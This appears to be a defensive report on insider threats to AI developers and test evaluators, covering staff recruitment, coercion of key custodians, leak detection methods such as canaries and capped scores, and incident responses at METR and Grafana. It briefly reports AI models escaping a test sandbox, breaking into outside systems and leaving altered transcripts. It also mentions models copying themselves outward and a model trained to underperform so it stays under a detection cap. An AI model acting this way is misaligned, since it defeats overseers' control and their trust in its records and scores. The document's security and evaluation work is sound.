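OpenAI trains its staff to recognise attempts to compromise them, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. OpenAI also warns about offers of money and attempts at seduction, and tells staff to avoid wearing its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The playground scenario is probably more useful than the warnings about seduction, because few people would think to report small talk.

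Staff are more likely to report an attempt to recruit them if their employer promises not to punish them for having accepted a dinner or answered a few questions before they became suspicious. The organisation can measure the reporting rate. It could, for example, tell staff that it runs occasional tests, then have a supposed consultant offer 20 of them $500 for an hour's conversation about their work. If six report the offer, the estimated reporting rate is 30%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Testing responses to coercion by faking threats to families would do far more harm than the measurement is worth.

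### Tracing and punishing a sold share

Custodians can also sell their shares of a key. Each share in Adi Shamir's scheme contains its custodian's number, so an investigator who finds a sold share can identify the seller. To avoid being identified, the seller can hide the share inside a program that accepts the other shares needed and outputs the key. In 2021 Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing, which lets an investigator who obtains such a program work out whose share it contains. Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a simpler version in 2024.

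In the earlier example with the secret 7, suppose a program contains one hidden share and takes one more as input. The investigator enters the second custodian's number, 2, with any value, then raises that value by 1 and compares the outputs. If the hidden share belongs to the first custodian, the program calculates 20 minus the value, so its output falls by 1. If it belongs to the third, the program calculates 10 less than three times the value, so its output rises by 3. Both calculations are modulo 11. In the version by Boneh and colleagues, the custodians' numbers are random and secret, which doubles the size of each share but makes the result much better evidence against a particular custodian.

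The investigator has to get hold of the program and run it repeatedly, which he can't do if the buyer keeps it to himself. The method also assumes that the buyer has too few shares to rebuild the key. A buyer with enough shares can rebuild the key and throw the shares away, and the investigator can't tell from the key who sold them.

Secret sharing with snitching, which Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to deter custodians from secretly combining their shares. Rebuilding the key requires a large number of hash calculations, which are assumed to be feasible on one machine but impractical to divide among several people who distrust one another. In the process, someone who takes part obtains proof that the others did too, and can use it to claim the others' deposits. If each custodian has deposited $100,000, three people splitting a $150,000 bribe would each gain $50,000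 but risk losing their $100,000 deposit to one of the others.

The fear disappears if the three are married, or if one manager controls them all. The deposits also have to be large compared with the bribe, which is hardly possible for a key that can release model weights worth billions of dollars. Fines are the wrong response to coercion, because a custodian who acted to save her family would lose her deposit just as a bribed one would.

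### When someone threatens a custodian

A criminal gains little by threatening someone who cannot do what he demands. If turning off the logging takes three of five custodians, a criminal who threatens one custodian's family must also find and threaten at least two other custodians, any of whom might go to the police. But this protects custodians only if the criminal knows about the rule. Otherwise he will make the threat anyway, and he may not believe a custodian who says she can't turn off the logging alone. The company should therefore publish the rule and say that nobody can override it, while keeping the custodians' names private.

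Organised criminals can threaten several people at once. In December 2004 a gang took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and sent both men to work as usual. That evening the gang stole £26.5 million from the bank's headquarters in Belfast.

A delay before an approval takes effect makes this kind of crime harder. Suppose an approval to turn off logging takes effect only after 48 hours, and all five custodians are notified and any of them can cancel it. The gang would have to keep control of several families for two days without anyone noticing. If the custodians live in different cities, it would also need a team in each. If a gang has a 20% chance of controlling one custodian undetected for that long, its chance of controlling three is 0.8%, provided the attempts are independent. The delay has to apply to everyone, because a gang will otherwise threaten whoever can waive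 it.

Delays and quorums don't protect a reviewer who can photograph her block of test questions at home, so her only protection is being able to get help.

### Raising an alarm while appearing to obey

A panic password lets a person log in under duress while sending a silent alarm. Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner found in 2008 that the best-known design, with one normal password and one panic password, works only against a narrow range of attackers. An attacker who knows about the design can demand both passwords and pick one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time.

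In one duress password scheme, a password consists of five dictionary words. One combination is the normal password, and every other combination of dictionary words raises the alarm. The victim can give an attacker as many working passwords as he demands without revealing the real one. Most typing mistakes produce something that isn't a word, which the system rejects without raising the alarm.

A monitoring engineer who is being forced to turn off logging could enter a panic password that makes the screen show logging as off while records still go to the outside store. This fails if the attacker can check whether the store is still receiving records, for instance through an AI agent he controls. The engineer would then be in more danger than if he had refused.

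If 100 employees each log in 250 times a year and enter a panic password by mistake once in 10,000 logins, the company will have two or three false alarms a year, and it may never have a real one. Sending police cars to the employee's house could get someone killed, so the company needs a response that is safe whether the alarm is real or false, such as a routine-sounding phone call with a question agreed in advance.

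### Help for the employee and the family

The engineer has until Sunday morning, so he has time to ask for help if he knows whom to call. The company should give staff a number that reaches someone outside their management at any hour. It should promise beforehand that it won't dismiss him for reporting late or for having already done part of what the man demanded. It should also suspend his access on full pay, when the police consider it safe, so that he can truthfully say he can no longer comply.

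When an employee reports a threat, his family may need a hotel, a guard and help with the daughter's school that same night. Somebody on duty should have the authority to spend the money without asking an executive. An employee who expects an argument over the bill may decide it is easier to give in and turn off logging for two hours.

The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that a 20-year-old travelled to San Francisco in April to kill the head of a major AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home and tried to set fire to a related business. The charges concern explosives and a firearm, not extortion, but the case gives developers reason to protect people at home as well as in the office.

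### Orders from an executive

An executive with power over three custodians' careers can get around a quorum requirement without bribing or threatening anyone, by telling them that the lawyers have approved the request and that refusing will delay a launch. Custodians need a written right to refuse and a way to record the request where the executive cannot delete it.

An executive who wants logging turned off could dismiss the custodians who refuse and appoint people who will agree. To prevent this, the company can leave appointments to its board or an outside body, and give new custodians no vote for their first 30 days. If an executive removed three of the five custodians at once, the other two could not approve anything for a month, so logging would stay on.

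The board may feel the same commercial pressure as executives. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that employees had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its program identifying and responding to risks. An evaluator or regulator with no stake in the launch date would be a useful second place to take such concerns.

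### Claims by funders and governments

A funder can obtain secrets legally, as OpenAI did when its contract for FrontierMath gave it most of the problems. An evaluator has the most power to resist before it signs a contract. It can insist that the funder gets no held-out questions, cannot veto publication and cannot withhold the remaining payments because it dislikes a score. It also needs enough income from other sources to withstand a later dispute. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer might have to close if that developer left, while one that gets 10% could probably survive.

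Governments can compel people as well as pay them. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one user of Lavabit, an American email service with about 400,000 users, and demanded the private key that protected every user's connections. The owner, Ladar Levison, first handed it over in tiny print on 11 sheets of paper. A judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so, then shut the service down. Levison held the key alone, so the court had to pressure only one person.

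A developer can make it harder for one government to compel a quorum by dividing custody among separate institutions, such as its own security department, an evaluator, a university, a law firm and a foreign safety institute. The countries the custodians are in matter more than which institutions they are. If five custodians are split between two countries, one country has at least three of them, enough to compel a 3-of-5 quorum. Preventing this requires at least three countries, with no more than two custodians in each.

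If the developer, its cloud provider and most of the custodians are in the United States, the American government can compel them all. Even if the custodians are in three countries, a government could ask its allies for help, seize the servers or order the developer to build a version of the system without the check. A state could also control the maker of the custodians' devices, as the CIA controlled Crypto AG.

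Some official demands are legitimate, such as those from a regulator investigating an accident. Dividing custody still helps in these cases because lawyers at several institutions see the demand and can ask a court to review it before anyone complies. A gag order may prevent them from telling the public, but an improper demand is harder to keep secret when five institutions know about it.

### The prosecution of a Google engineer

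In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

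The judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000.

Ding moved over 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account in about a year, according to trial evidence described in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his identity card to make him appear to be in the office. A Chinese startup offered him a senior job several months after he began copying files, so training staff to report approaches would not have stopped the first thefts. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected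 this defence, but if the claim is true, Google controlled access to the files poorly.

### The case against an OpenAI engineer

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the charge. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team searching for surveillance equipment found a device in a conference room on 30 September. OpenAI reduced Alfozan's access gradually to avoid disrupting the FBI's investigation, and dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. The company found no sign that he had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data.

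According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors say the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. They also say his laptop held over 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. His lawyers say prosecutors have produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

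Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer committed espionage, stole trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but later said his computer contained trade-secret material, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, remarking that there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the next day for his return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and that a hearing was due on 3 December. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, and the maximum sentence is five years, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

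A case at another company provides firmer evidence that a state will pay insiders. Prosecutors said Saudi Arabia gave Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, $300,000 and a luxury watch for information about its critics, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. A jury convicted him in 2022. A colleague, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly accessed 6,000 users' data and left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could charge him.

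These cases don't show how common such insiders are. A security consultant told the Wall Street Journal that catching one means "there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no evidence for the number, and his firm sells threat assessments.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic revised the policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The revised standard requires protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state.

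Anthropic therefore did not promise to stop the people a thief would most want to bribe. The exclusion is defensible, because the standard was mainly a precaution against terrorists and other small groups, who would find it hard to recruit a trusted engineer, and a narrow promise is better than one the company cannot keep. But Anthropic left it unclear whether cloud companies' employees who could access the weights also counted as insiders.

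Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Its new approach relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal is to keep central records of important development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic describes the roadmap as public goals rather than firm commitments.

RAND (2024) defines five security levels for protecting model weights, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. The third is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth and fifth are meant to stop operations by leading states. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom only two specialised in insider threats. Some of its reasoning applies poorly to other secrets. For example, a company can protect frontier weights by limiting how fast anyone copies them, because they fill terabytes, but this would do little to protect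 500 test questions, which fit easily on a phone.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect against threats that include insiders. The measures include background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased model weights, training in recognising insider threats, and precautions against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

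| Standard | Insiders it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff without access to systems that process weights | Excludes staff with such access and insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Staff and AI systems that behave suspiciously | The records and searches are goals, not commitments |
| RAND, level 3 | Insiders in general | Advice that no one has to follow, limited to weights |
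| EU Code of Practice | Staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and models themselves | Voluntary, and says little about test questions |

An evaluator could meet all of these standards and still let every employee read its test. It should write its own commitment that states how many people can read a question, how many must approve an action, and which insiders it does not expect to stop.

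### Vetting, monitoring and nationality

Background checks can reveal serious debts or an undeclared second job, but they miss people whose circumstances change later. Asking staff about these every year would help, but it means collecting more private information. An evaluator can limit this by questioning only people with access to secrets, asking all of them the same questions, and keeping the answers from their managers.

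Mint reports that some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. It also notes that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, with exceptions, such as when a law or government contract restricts who can do the work.

Selecting staff by nationality would also achieve little. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees come from one country and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year, while the other 900 each have a 0.1% chance. The company can expect 1.1 leaks a year. Replacing those 100 people, nearly all of them honest, with people at the lower risk would reduce that to 1.0. This is a reduction of about 9%, whereas halving the number of people with access would halve the expected number of leaks.

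Concentrating on one nationality can do harm, as the United States has found. Under the China Initiative, which ended in 2022, the US government brought a series of mostly unsuccessful prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Wire China notes that rights groups criticised them. Such a focus also draws attention away from everyone else, including insiders like John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union while serving in the US Navy.

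Nationality can matter to coercion, because a government can more easily threaten relatives who live under its control. An employer can ask everyone with access whether somebody could put pressure on their family, and offer help or a less exposed role to those who say yes. People will stop answering honestly if honest answers lead to dismissal.

An evaluator can easily justify recording who opened which test question, since it needs the record anyway. Reading employees' private messages is much more intrusive, and European data-protection law requires an employer to show that such monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Monitoring messages also produces many false accusations. Suppose a monitoring program flags 80% of leakers and 5% of honest employees each year. In a company of 1,000 people with two leakers, it would flag about 52 people, of whom at most two had leaked anything.

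A flag like that justifies a closer look at the records and a private conversation. Whoever holds the conversation should be able to offer help, such as a loan to the evaluator's employee who is in debt. Lending her $20,000 could cost less than replacing the 100 questions she reads.

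## Detecting a leak, tracing it and responding

If the evaluator's employee sells her 100 questions anyway, neither she nor the buyer is likely to report it, so the evaluator has to look for traces in its own records and in models' answers. Stolen credentials are usually easier to detect, because a thief has to use them on somebody's systems.

### Access logs

A log of who opened which question is reliable only if the people it covers cannot edit it. Without such a log, catching an insider may depend on luck. Nickolas Sharp altered his employer's logs and hid his IP address behind a commercial VPN. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a brief internet outage at his home exposed his real address while he was stealing data.

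Records of AI agents' actions need the same protection. Angulo and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators therefore need to record an agent's network traffic on equipment the agent cannot reach.

Logs work best when an insider looks at things outside their normal work. Rippling, a company that sells personnel software, alleges that an employee spying for its competitor Deel searched its systems for the word "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months. Logs work badly when the theft looks like normal work. If the evaluator's employee opens her own block on a working day and photographs it, the log entry is the same as if she had opened it to check the answers.

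Some leaks are accidental. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a restricted test and stored a hash of each question instead of its text. A scan of the data before publication searched for short runs of words from the questions and found 5,669 matches in 198 files, because the model had repeated the questions in its reasoning. The files were withheld. An evaluator can run this kind of scan on everything it publishes or sends out. The scan compares hashed fragments, so whoever runs it doesn't need to read the test. It would miss a photograph or a thorough paraphrase.

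### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the software company caught an intruder this way. In April 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of its automated workflows, copied stored credentials and ran a program to test whether they worked. One of the credentials was a decoy for Amazon's cloud service, and testing it alerted Grafana's security team. The team contained the intrusion within minutes, although the attacker later deleted some traces.

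Grafana puts a different decoy in each location, so an alert also shows where the thief has been. Disguising the decoys matters, because the attacker's program could recognise some free ones without trying them. Thieves who already know which key they want won't touch a decoy, and neither will an insider who uses only her own account.

Announcing the decoys to staff reduces false alarms but warns a disloyal employee. Before Grafana announced its decoys, several employees set them off while looking around, and the company cleared those employees after asking why they had opened the credentials. An evaluator could tell staff that decoys exist without saying where they are, and promise that setting one off will lead to a question rather than discipline.

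A decoy can also test a particular suspicion. Rippling says it sent Deel's leadership a letter implying that a chat channel, which was actually empty, held messages of interest to them. Rippling alleges that its employee then searched for the channel. This would be stronger evidence than his earlier searches, because it would connect him to the people who received the letter. Fortune (2025) reported that he later told an Irish court in an affidavit that Deel had paid him for confidential information. Deel has denied wrongdoing.

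### Canary strings

The best-known canary for AI tests is a long random string added in 2022 to the files of BIG-bench, a public collection of language tasks. Developers were supposed to search their training data for the string and remove any document containing it. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it, as GPT-4 and two older Claude models could. This doesn't prove that anyone trained those models on the test, because people have also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation.

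Google confirmed that it does not filter by canary string and looks for the text of test questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this is better, since it also catches copies without the string. That may be true for public tests, but a developer cannot search for the text of private questions without having them.

A canary on a private test should appear nowhere else. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same token for its public repository and its unpublished questions. When a model reproduces the token, that indicates a leak of the unpublished questions only if the model's developer never had access to the repository, which will be hard to establish because the repository is public. A separate token for the unpublished questions would avoid the problem.

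The test's maintainers look for exact copies of the token and then for near misses, which they score by how many characters would have to change. The token has 28 characters, but 22 of them spell out the test's name and the word "canary" with hyphens. A model that guessed those 22 and got the last six wrong would still match 79% of the token, so the alarm threshold has to be well above that.

Canary strings mainly catch careless developers. Someone who buys stolen questions can easily delete the string, and a photograph of the questions may not include it. A developer that filters its training data properly removes the string along with the questions. A model's failure to reproduce the string is therefore no evidence that the test is still secret.

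### Score gaps between blocks

A leaked question can raise a model's score even if the thief has removed every marker. The evaluator can look for this by comparing the model's scores on the five blocks. In the earlier example, a model that can solve 40% of the 500 questions without memorisation has memorised one block, so it scores 100% on that block and 52% overall. It could not plausibly get that block score by chance.

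If only 20 questions from the block leak, the model gets those right and 40% of the other 80, so its expected score on the block is 52%. The standard error of a 100-question score at 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so 52% is about 2.4 standard errors above 40%. A model that had not seen the leaked questions would score at least 52% on a given block about 1% of the time. With five blocks, the chance that at least one reaches 52% is about 5%. An evaluator that tests ten models a year would therefore see such a block in about 40% of years even if nothing had leaked.

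To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 1% per model, the evaluator could raise an alarm only when a model scores 55% or more on a block. It would then detect the leak of 20 questions only about 28% of the time. About 33 of the block's 100 questions would have to leak for the evaluator to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

Asking the same questions again doesn't solve this, because if these 100 questions happen to be easy for a model, they will be easy every time. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats all of a model's answers to one item, including answers to altered versions, as a single observation. If the evaluator runs the block five times and counts 500 independent answers, the same 12-point gap will look like 5.5 standard errors.

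A gap can also have an innocent cause, such as a model that is good at chemistry scoring higher on a block with more chemistry questions. The evaluator should check whether similar models also do unusually well on that block. It should also compare scores on the whole test with scores on a reserve set that it has never sent out, because someone who leaks 20 questions from every block raises all five scores equally and leaves no gap.

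### CapBencher

*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, ICML, 2026) makes leaked answers easier to detect by limiting the expected score of a model that hasn't seen them. For a mathematics test, it changes each question to ask for the correct answer plus or minus 1. Either result is acceptable, but the test's creator picks one at random and marks only that one right. A model that solves every problem still has to guess which one was picked, so its expected score is 50%. With *L* equally likely answers, the cap is 1/*L*.

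The test for exposure is a one-sided binomial test, which calculates how often a perfect solver would score at least as well as the model did by guessing. With 500 questions and a cap of 50%, a perfect solver would get 269 or more right (53.8%) slightly less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator needs only the model's answers.

Ishida and colleagues trained open models from several families on capped tests, and the models' scores rose above the cap. Larger models exceeded it after fewer passes through the data. Training on the English version also raised scores in other languages, and the method detected this too.

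They also simulated a private leaderboard that reveals only a total score. Three models each scored about 40% on a capped version of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. A program then repeatedly combined the three models' weights and kept the combinations that scored best. The resulting model scored 56.5%, above the 50% cap, though the program never saw an answer. An evaluator that lets a developer submit many versions of a model could use a cap to detect this kind of selection.

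Capping also makes scores less precise. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of the estimated true accuracy rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. The lost precision matters little when models' scores are far apart, and Ishida and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable.

A more serious limitation is that weak models can gain a lot from a leak without reaching the cap. The table applies a 50% cap to the earlier example of a model that can solve 40% of the questions, and assumes the model has perfectly learned the marked answers to the leaked questions.

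| Leak | Ordinary total | Highest ordinary block | Capped total | Highest capped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 questions from one block | 42.4% | 52% | 23.2% | 36% |
| One whole block | 52% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| 20 questions from each block | 52% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

None of these leaks brings the capped total near 50%. About 42% of the test would have to leak for this model's expected total to reach 53.8%. For a model that can solve 90% of the questions, leaking one block is enough to pass that level, because it raises the expected score from 45% to 56%.

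The cap works much better on separate blocks. If one whole block leaks, the model scores 100% on questions where the expected score without a leak is at most 50%. Even the leak of 20 questions becomes easier to see. The block's expected score rises from 20% to 36%, a gap of four standard errors compared with 2.4 on the ordinary test. This is still below the cap, so the evaluator has to compare the blocks to find the leak. Ishida and colleagues propose an additional check for partial leaks, in which a trusted evaluator uses the original answers.

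The method also depends on which answers leak. An author who sells her original solutions gives the buyer the true answers but not the random choices. A model trained on them would still have an expected score of at most 50%, so the evaluator couldn't tell it from a strong model that hadn't seen the answers. A developer that knows about the cap can also train its model to miss enough questions to stay below it.

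### Marking one person's copy

The signals so far can suggest that a test leaked but not from whom. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant answers that only a model trained on the test would learn. They choose several unusual phrases, assign each a random answer option, and add questions containing each phrase, with its assigned option marked correct. On MMLU-Pro, a public test with ten options per question, a model that was not trained on the test has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the assigned option for each phrase. With eight phrases, the chance that it favours the assigned option for seven or more is 0.000073%.

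Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models. After one round of training on the marked test, every model matched at least seven of the eight phrases, whereas none had matched more than one before.

DyePack marks a whole test, but an evaluator could adapt it to mark each person's copy by assigning different options as the correct answers. This would work for an engineer who handles the file without reading it. A reviewer checking for wrong answers would probably notice them, so in her copy the evaluator can instead change harmless details, such as the volume of a tank in a physics problem, and adjust the answer to match.

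Suppose five questions in a reviewer's copy each contain a number chosen at random from ten possibilities. The evaluator later removes those numbers and asks a suspect model to fill them in. A model that had never been exposed to that copy would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five right. The evaluator should run this check on its own machines if it can, because sending the questions elsewhere would expose them again.

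*STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes detecting leaks by varying a text's wording. Software writes several versions of the text, each with a statistical pattern in its choice of words. The owner releases one version, keeps the others, and later checks whether a model predicts the released version better than the others. The check requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. Rephrasing can also introduce mistakes into the questions.

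All these marks must be in place before the leak. Two readers who compare their copies can find and remove the differences, and a patient seller can remove the marks by rewriting everything. Marks also can't identify an author who leaks her own questions, because she has the unmarked original. Marking test copies doesn't help trace leaked keys, which need a method such as traceable secret sharing.

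### METR's stolen API key

The theft of METR's API key in March 2026 shows how long a leak can last when nobody is watching for the right signal. A researcher's personal cloud server exposed the key. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login, and had used AI to write the application. When the login check failed, the application let everyone in, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

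METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names suggesting AI agents. After getting the API key from one of the agents on the server, the attacker installed a separate login key to get back in. Over three weeks, the attacker used the API key to run public models, using about $600,000 worth of credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value, not money METR lost.

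METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations use enormous amounts of computing, and staff were used to strange errors about exceeding usage limits, many of them false. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the developer had refused for exceeding those limits. No bill arrived because the credits were free, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

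Use averaged almost $29,000 a day. An alert set at $5,000 a day would probably have gone off on the first day, although a large evaluation might have triggered it too. Such an alert is useful only if someone compares the spending with a list of planned runs.

When METR realised that the extra use did not belong to any evaluation, it traced the use to the researcher's server. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk and replaced every credential stored on it. It also copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it, and told the AI company concerned. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings independently. Neither METR nor Calif found any compromise beyond the one key.

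METR then tightened its rules against putting its credentials or data on outside machines and began requiring a security review before researchers make an application public. It expanded its monitoring, worked to eliminate meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts where the supplier allowed them. After the attacks in May, it hired a head of security and set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys.

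### What to do after a leak

An organisation should preserve evidence before it cleans anything up, by copying the logs, the disks of affected machines and the suspect model's answers to a place that nobody under investigation can reach. If an attacker is still active on a machine, the organisation should disconnect the machine before copying it. Reinstalling the machine immediately would remove the attacker, but also any sign of what they took.

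The next step is to revoke access. After a tip that hackers were targeting it in May, METR turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. Restoring services required care. The initial shutdown included the flawed part of METR's transcript viewer, which METR restored a few days later without noticing the bug.

The third step is to replace every key that might have leaked. In May 2026, malicious code from a supplier's compromised software exposed Grafana Labs' credentials. Grafana detected the attack on 11 May and replaced the credentials it thought were affected, but missed one. Grafana Labs (2026) explained that it had wrongly judged one automated workflow to be unaffected. On 14 May attackers used the missed credential to start copying Grafana's private code, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

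The second attempt was much broader. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company confirmed the compromise at 17:39 on 16 May and suspended every application connected to its code store within four hours. It needed almost 30 hours to replace or suspend the last credential that the attackers might have reached. In a large organisation, even a careful search is likely to miss a credential. If 200 are exposed and staff have a 99% chance of identifying each one, the chance of missing at least one is 87%. It is safer to replace every credential the compromised system could reach and then try the old ones to confirm that they fail.

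If questions have leaked, the evaluator should withdraw the whole block they came from, because it usually won't know which 20 of the block's 100 questions the buyer received. It then recalculates every model's score on the remaining questions. In the earlier example, the model with 52% had 160 right answers among the 400 questions outside the leaked block, so its corrected score is 40%. A rival that can solve half the questions stays at about 50% and moves ahead. The standard error grows only from 2.2 to 2.4 points, while the correction removes a 12-point mistake.

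The evaluator should correct every published score that the leak could have affected, going back to the earliest date someone could have taken the questions. If it isn't sure there was a leak, it can mark the scores as under review. The correction should not accuse the developer of cheating, because the questions may have entered its training data without anyone there knowing.

Finally, the evaluator tells the developers whose scores changed, anyone who used those scores to decide whether a model was safe, and the suppliers of the questions. METR published its account of the March theft at the end of August. That delay did little harm, since outsiders were not relying on the stolen key. But the evaluator needs to correct a wrong score publicly within days, because people will keep using it.

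### From a copy to a person

A marked question shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it or why. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance that a reviewer sells her copy, a 0.3% chance that someone forces her to hand it over, and a 1.2% chance that someone hacks her laptop or she loses the file. The total risk is 2%, so if her copy turns up, the probability that she sold it is only 25%. An evaluator that dismissed her for selling it would probably be wrong.

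Somebody could also frame the reviewer, as Sharp tried to frame his colleagues. An administrator who can open all the marked copies could leak hers instead of his own. The evaluator should therefore keep the list of marks away from anyone who can open the copies, and nobody with access to the leaked block should help investigate.

Sharp later posed as a whistleblower and planted false stories blaming an outside hacker. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, his employer's shares then fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion. Investigators should check any anonymous tip that names a culprit.

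Investigators should examine the reviewer's devices and account before they question her. A login from an unfamiliar computer would point to hacking. A normal login followed by a large download could mean that she sold the questions, was threatened or made an honest mistake, and investigators can't tell which from the logs alone. Meanwhile, the evaluator can protect the questions without singling her out by suspending everyone's access to that block, keeping them all on full pay and giving them the same explanation.

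The first conversation with a suspected employee should be in person, because anyone threatening or hacking her may be reading her messages. Someone outside her management can ask whether she has lost a device, noticed anything odd or felt pressured by anyone, and offer help before mentioning any suspicion. If she is later accused, she should receive the accusation in writing, with enough of the evidence to answer it. Even if she handed over the evaluation questions, she may have done so to protect her child.

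### Drills

Grafana recommends triggering a few decoys on purpose after installing them, to check that the alerts arrive and that people know what to do. The same kind of test works for quorums, blocks and response plans. Three drills cover the most important failures.

In the first, the organiser secretly asks one of the five custodians not to answer, then requests an approval that needs three. The other four should be able to give it within the allowed time. For the test questions, one of a block's two readers stays away while the other corrects a faulty item. If the work stops, or if someone gets around the rule by borrowing the missing person's card, the organisation has found a single point of failure.

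In the second drill, one custodian pretends to have been bribed. Using only her real access, she tries to get a test system's logging turned off. She might tell two colleagues that the lawyers have approved the request and ask them to sign quickly. The drill succeeds if they refuse and at least one reports her. The organiser should record how long it takes for someone to report her and tell everyone afterwards that she was acting on instructions.

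An evaluator can also rehearse the sale of questions. It trains a small public model on one block of questions, using its own isolated machines, and gives the model's scores to analysts who don't know which block it used. The analysts also receive scores from several models that were not trained on any of the questions. They should easily detect the leak of a whole block, but will often miss a leak of 20 questions. The number of clean models they wrongly flag matters as much as the number of leaks they catch. The evaluator has to delete the trained model afterwards because it contains part of the test.

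In the third drill, security staff play attackers who have stolen an administrator's account. From an unfamiliar computer, they try to add themselves to the list of readers, change the approval rule on a test system, delete a log and use a decoy key. Someone outside the administrators' team should notice and close the account. The organiser measures how long this takes, then tries every credential the account could reach to see whether the team missed one, as Grafana did.

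Passing a few drills is only weak evidence that an arrangement works. An arrangement that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 5% of the time, and an organisation that runs each drill every three months needs two and a half years to run it ten times. Failures are more informative, because even one can reveal a forgotten permission or an alert that still goes to a former employee.
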